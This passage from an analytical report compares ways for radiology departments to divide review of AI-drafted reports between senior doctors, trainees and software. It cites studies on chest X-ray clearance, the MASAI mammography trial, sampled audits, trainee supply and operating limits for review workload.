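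An 80% catch rate may also be optimistic. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either AI or another radiologist had already marked. They found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). Those 52 cancers were probably hard to detect, since a first reader had missed them. The test set also contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would.

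Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting an error when it came from AI rather than a person, mostly because they removed more of the AI's false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. They made corrections in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was AI or human, compared with 13.6% when they didn't, which is a good reason to label AI drafts clearly.

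### Five ways to divide the work

The table applies five arrangements to the department above. The savings are relative to the 26 hours it needs if seniors check everything.

| Arrangement | Senior time saved | New failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors review every draft | None | Hurried checks miss AI errors | Everyday use, with no measured catch rate |
| Trainees review first, then seniors | 3 hours, if trainees halve the cases needing full work | Seniors trust a draft that a trainee has already accepted | Timings of junior radiologists' drafts only |
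| AI clears a fifth of cases alone | 4 hours | Nobody sees a missed finding | Studies in which AI's answers did not affect care |
| AI replaces one of two readers | None here, but a third or more of reading time where two people read each scan | More disagreements to settle | A large randomised trial and several retrospective studies |
| Seniors audit 5% of released reports | 22 hours | Nearly all individual errors reach patients | A proposal, with no trial |

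Human supervision ratios can't settle the choice, because they depend on a trained person staying with each patient.

### Trainee review before senior review

At the two Beijing hospitals that Liu and colleagues studied, a junior radiologist already drafted each report and a senior one reviewed and finalised it. Both could see the lung nodules that the software had marked.

At the hospital where drafting became faster, average time per chest scan fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.6 by the second year after the software arrived. Liu and colleagues calculate that this would save two hours a day for a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans. If the juniors spent that time on more scans, they would produce about 39% more drafts for the seniors to review.

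The paper argues that AI doesn't merely shift the workload. It relies partly on *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team in which accuracy after senior review remained stable. But accuracy could have remained stable because the seniors worked harder. The software also led to more false positives at first, and someone had to remove them. The researchers collected the seniors' reporting times but did not analyse them, so the data needed to test the paper's claim may already exist.

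It is also unclear who should get the software first. Liu and colleagues suggest that one hospital adapted faster because its radiologists were more experienced, but they found no significant difference in the software's effect by seniority.

In the illustrative department, trainee review saves senior time only if trainees repair drafts that would otherwise need a senior's full attention. Cutting those cases from 40 to 20 would save three senior hours, but trainees would spend 20 hours checking drafts, even at three minutes each. That could be worthwhile if they learn from it, but a hospital that has lost its trainees can't use this arrangement.

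### AI clearance of normal scans

The most direct way to reduce checking is to let software report normal scans without a doctor. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could identify such scans at five NHS hospital sites. The software analysed 63,083 chest X-rays over 12 months in a silent trial, in which its results did not affect patients' care. It classified 12,422 (20%) as normal, and expert review found that it had missed something clinically significant in 31 of these.

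Storey and colleagues report that the software missed findings in 0.05% of all the X-rays. Among the X-rays it classified as normal, which no radiologist would read under autonomous reporting, the miss rate was one in 400. The true rate may be higher, because the study compared the software with radiologists' reports and so could not count findings that both had missed.

The software recognised only 35% of normal X-rays as normal, so radiologists would still have had to read the other 65%. A less cautious setting clears more scans but misses more disease. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a Danish study in which the software cleared 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays when it missed 0.1% of the remarkable ones, and 52.7% when it missed 2%. Radiologists' reports missed about 13% of the remarkable ones, but the software's mistakes were potentially more serious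 on average.

If software cleared 80 of the 400 drafts in the example, the seniors would save four hours but still have only 2.1 minutes for each remaining check, up from 1.7. At the British miss rate, the cleared scans would include one significant miss about every five days. Clearance would save even less in a department that mostly reads CT and MRI. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a model of future staffing, assumes that such clearance could remove 40% of the work on X-rays and 50% on mammograms, but only 3% on other scans.

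Hospitals should also be wary of claims about how often a "normal" result is correct, because that figure depends on how rare the disease is. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes software that was right 99.7% of the time when it reported no collapsed lung. Only four of the 346 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the software missed one of them. A program that called every X-ray clear would have been right 98.8% of the time.

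British law currently prohibits autonomous AI reporting because radiation rules require a person to sign off each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

A more cautious arrangement uses AI only to sort the queue. At the Singapore clinic in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, radiologists report X-rays the same day if AI flags them as abnormal, and by the next day if it doesn't. They still report every X-ray, so sorting saves no reading time. Sorting could let radiologists give difficult cases more attention, but *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) found no documented evidence that it does. It may not help patients much either. In a randomised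 trial at five English NHS trusts, sorting chest X-rays with AI did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis (UCLH, 2026).

### AI in place of one of two readers

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence for giving AI part of the doctors' work. In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. The AI scored each one from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. One radiologist read the rest and could use the AI's marks as support. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

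*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover 105,915 women. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

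Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with the same specificity of 98.5%. Sánchez reports that with AI, radiologists did 44.2% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the additional cancers may have been overdiagnosed.

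MASAI is good evidence that AI can safely remove much of the second reading in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't support removing the only reader, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Double reading isn't standard in the United States, according to RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*, so a clinic there with one reader per mammogram would have no second reading to remove.

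The software version also affects how many cancers get a second reader. In Norwegian data, the version that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. Under the trial's rule, only one reader would have examined about 13% of those cancers with the older version and about 7% with the newer one.

Other studies have tested a wider range of roles for AI on past mammograms.

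| Study | Role of AI | Fewer human readings | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish simulation | Replaces the first reader | 48.8% | Maintained |
| Danish simulation | Replaces the second reader | 48.7% | Sensitivity 1.5% lower |
| Danish simulation | Decides low-risk and high-risk cases alone | 49.7% | Slightly higher |
| British study with new arbitration | Replaces the second reader | 46% | No worse, within a 5% margin |
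| Norwegian analysis | Chooses which scans radiologists read | About 70% | Misses 2.7% of cancers found by screening |

The Danish figures, reported by RSNA, come from a simulation using more than 249,000 mammograms. The researchers combined AI results with decisions that radiologists had already made, so they could not show whether AI would have changed those decisions. The Norwegian estimate, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), is also retrospective.

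The British study is more realistic because people made new decisions with access to the AI output. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated. At one centre they reviewed only disagreements between the first reader and the AI, and at the other they reviewed every case that either had flagged for recall.

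Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The paper estimates that reading time fell by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Under the same assumption, its published counts give a saving of about 34%. If a centre had its most senior readers do all the arbitration and others do the ordinary reading, the senior readers would have more work than before.

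The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. The cancer was found between screening rounds in 28 of them and at the next round in 52. The arbitrators were not always at fault. In 36 of the 84 women whose records showed where the cancer was, the AI had not marked the right place, so a doctor who checked the marked spot would have found no cancer. Better software will find more cancers only if the people who settle disagreements can tell when it is right.

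### Sampled audit

Seniors could instead let reports go out and reread a random sample afterwards. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for X-rays that AI classifies as normal, because radiologists would otherwise have no routine way to notice the AI's errors. In the example, rereading 5% of the reports would mean 20 full readings a day, which would take four hours. Eight reports a day would be wrong, but the sample would include one of them only every two or three days, and by then another doctor might have acted on it.

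An audit is better at detecting a general decline. If an update doubled the error rate from 2% to 4%, the seniors would need to reread about 390 reports to have an 80% chance of noticing. At 20 a day, that would take almost three weeks, during which the software would produce about 160 extra wrong reports. A larger daily sample after each update would shorten the delay.

A hospital can see within days if its mammography software has a high recall rate, but software that recalls too few women may look efficient until their cancers appear. When researchers ran Google's software alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, it recalled more women than planned in the first two weeks, according to O'Hare. They adjusted its threshold, but it still recalled more women than the human readers did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* attributes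 the need for adjustment to a shift in the data.

Audits of cleared scans need to be large for the same reason. If seniors reread four of the 80 X-rays cleared each day (5%), they would find a significant miss about once every 100 days at the British rate.

### What happens to trainees and the future supply of seniors

Routine cases also teach trainees what normal looks like. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* says that some consider it harder to call an image normal with confidence than to identify disease. If AI takes the normal X-rays, trainees will see fewer of them, and the seniors' remaining cases will be harder on average. The paper suggests that trainees work through selected normal cases or write second reports on scans that AI has cleared. These reports could also count towards the audit if a senior checked the cases where the trainee and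 the AI disagreed.

The evidence that AI weakens training is thin. The closest study Sánchez describes is about doctors losing a skill. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopy, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in patients or staffing may have contributed to the drop. It also doesn't show what happens to trainees who never acquire the skill.

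In the Shanghai emergency reports, two juniors who had drafted many reports at night needed fewer corrections than a colleague who had drafted fewer. This is consistent with trainees learning from volume, but the better juniors may have drafted more because they were faster. Stronger evidence would require following trainees who learned with AI into senior posts, and drafting software is too new for that.

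Hospitals could also reduce the supply of senior doctors by cutting training posts. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior radiologists, 5% leave each year, and 50 trainees qualify to replace them after five years of training. If hospitals cut new training posts by a fifth because AI does the routine work, the number of senior radiologists won't change for five years. Ten years after that, it will have fallen to about 920. If hospitals then restore the posts, the first additional radiologists will qualify five years later.

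Britain is short of about 30% of the radiologists it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. A hospital that cuts a training post saves money now, but the resulting shortage comes years later and affects other hospitals too. AI could also improve training if hospitals gave trainees the time it saves for teaching and difficult cases, though hospitals would have to set that time aside on the rota.

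### Operating limits for AI review

Under any arrangement, a department can set limits that show when its seniors can no longer check work properly. The limits below are examples for the department with three seniors, and each hospital would need to set its own.

| Measure | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Review time | At most 276 drafts a day, to allow three minutes per check |
| Queue length | No more drafts than the seniors can finish in their remaining protected time |
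| Override rate | Investigate if seniors add missed findings half as often as before |
| Seeded errors | Investigate if seniors catch fewer than 42 of 60 |
| Intake | Pause new drafts when the queue exceeds its limit |

Each type of scan needs its own limit on review time. The Beijing study treated half a minute as too short for a real CT draft, but about half of the AI-assisted X-ray reports in Singapore took 32 seconds or less. A department should start timing when the radiologist opens the images, because reading the draft without them does not check it. It should record times by hour of the shift, because an average can hide a rushed last hour.

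It is more useful to measure the queue in minutes of work than in number of drafts. If a draft takes 3.9 minutes on average, three seniors who each have two protected hours left can finish about 92. Waiting times can change abruptly with staffing. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) modelled the queue for lung-clot scans and found that adding a fourth radiologist during working hours reduced the time saved by AI sorting to almost nothing. With slightly less frequent scans and one fewer radiologist outside working hours, AI sorting would have saved nearly an hour.

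A department that tracks the override rate, the share of AI drafts in which the doctor changes a finding, should count additions separately. A doctor can remove a finding by looking only at the AI's mark, but has to search the rest of the image to add one. In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of X-rays and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists remained vigilant, but the removals don't show that they searched the rest of the image. A fall in additions could mean that the software has improved or that the seniors have stopped searching.

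Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. If seniors normally catch 80% of them, they would catch fewer than 42 out of 60 by chance only about 2% of the time. If their catch rate had dropped to 60%, they would do so more than 90% of the time. The test depends on planted errors that resemble the software's real ones, since obvious mistakes would inflate the measured catch rate.

The pause should be automatic, because tired doctors are poor judges of their own fatigue and may not want to leave patients waiting. It would protect the time and authority that two of the four oversight conditions require. Urgent scans would go straight to a senior for a full reading, and the department would hold routine ones, send them elsewhere or call in another doctor. A pause may make patients wait longer, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have already gone more than 30 days without a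 report.

The department in the example receives 400 drafts a day and can check about 276 properly, so it would pause intake every day. If it held the excess drafts, it would have more than 600 waiting after five days. A pause can protect patients on an unusually busy day, but this department needs more seniors or fewer drafts.
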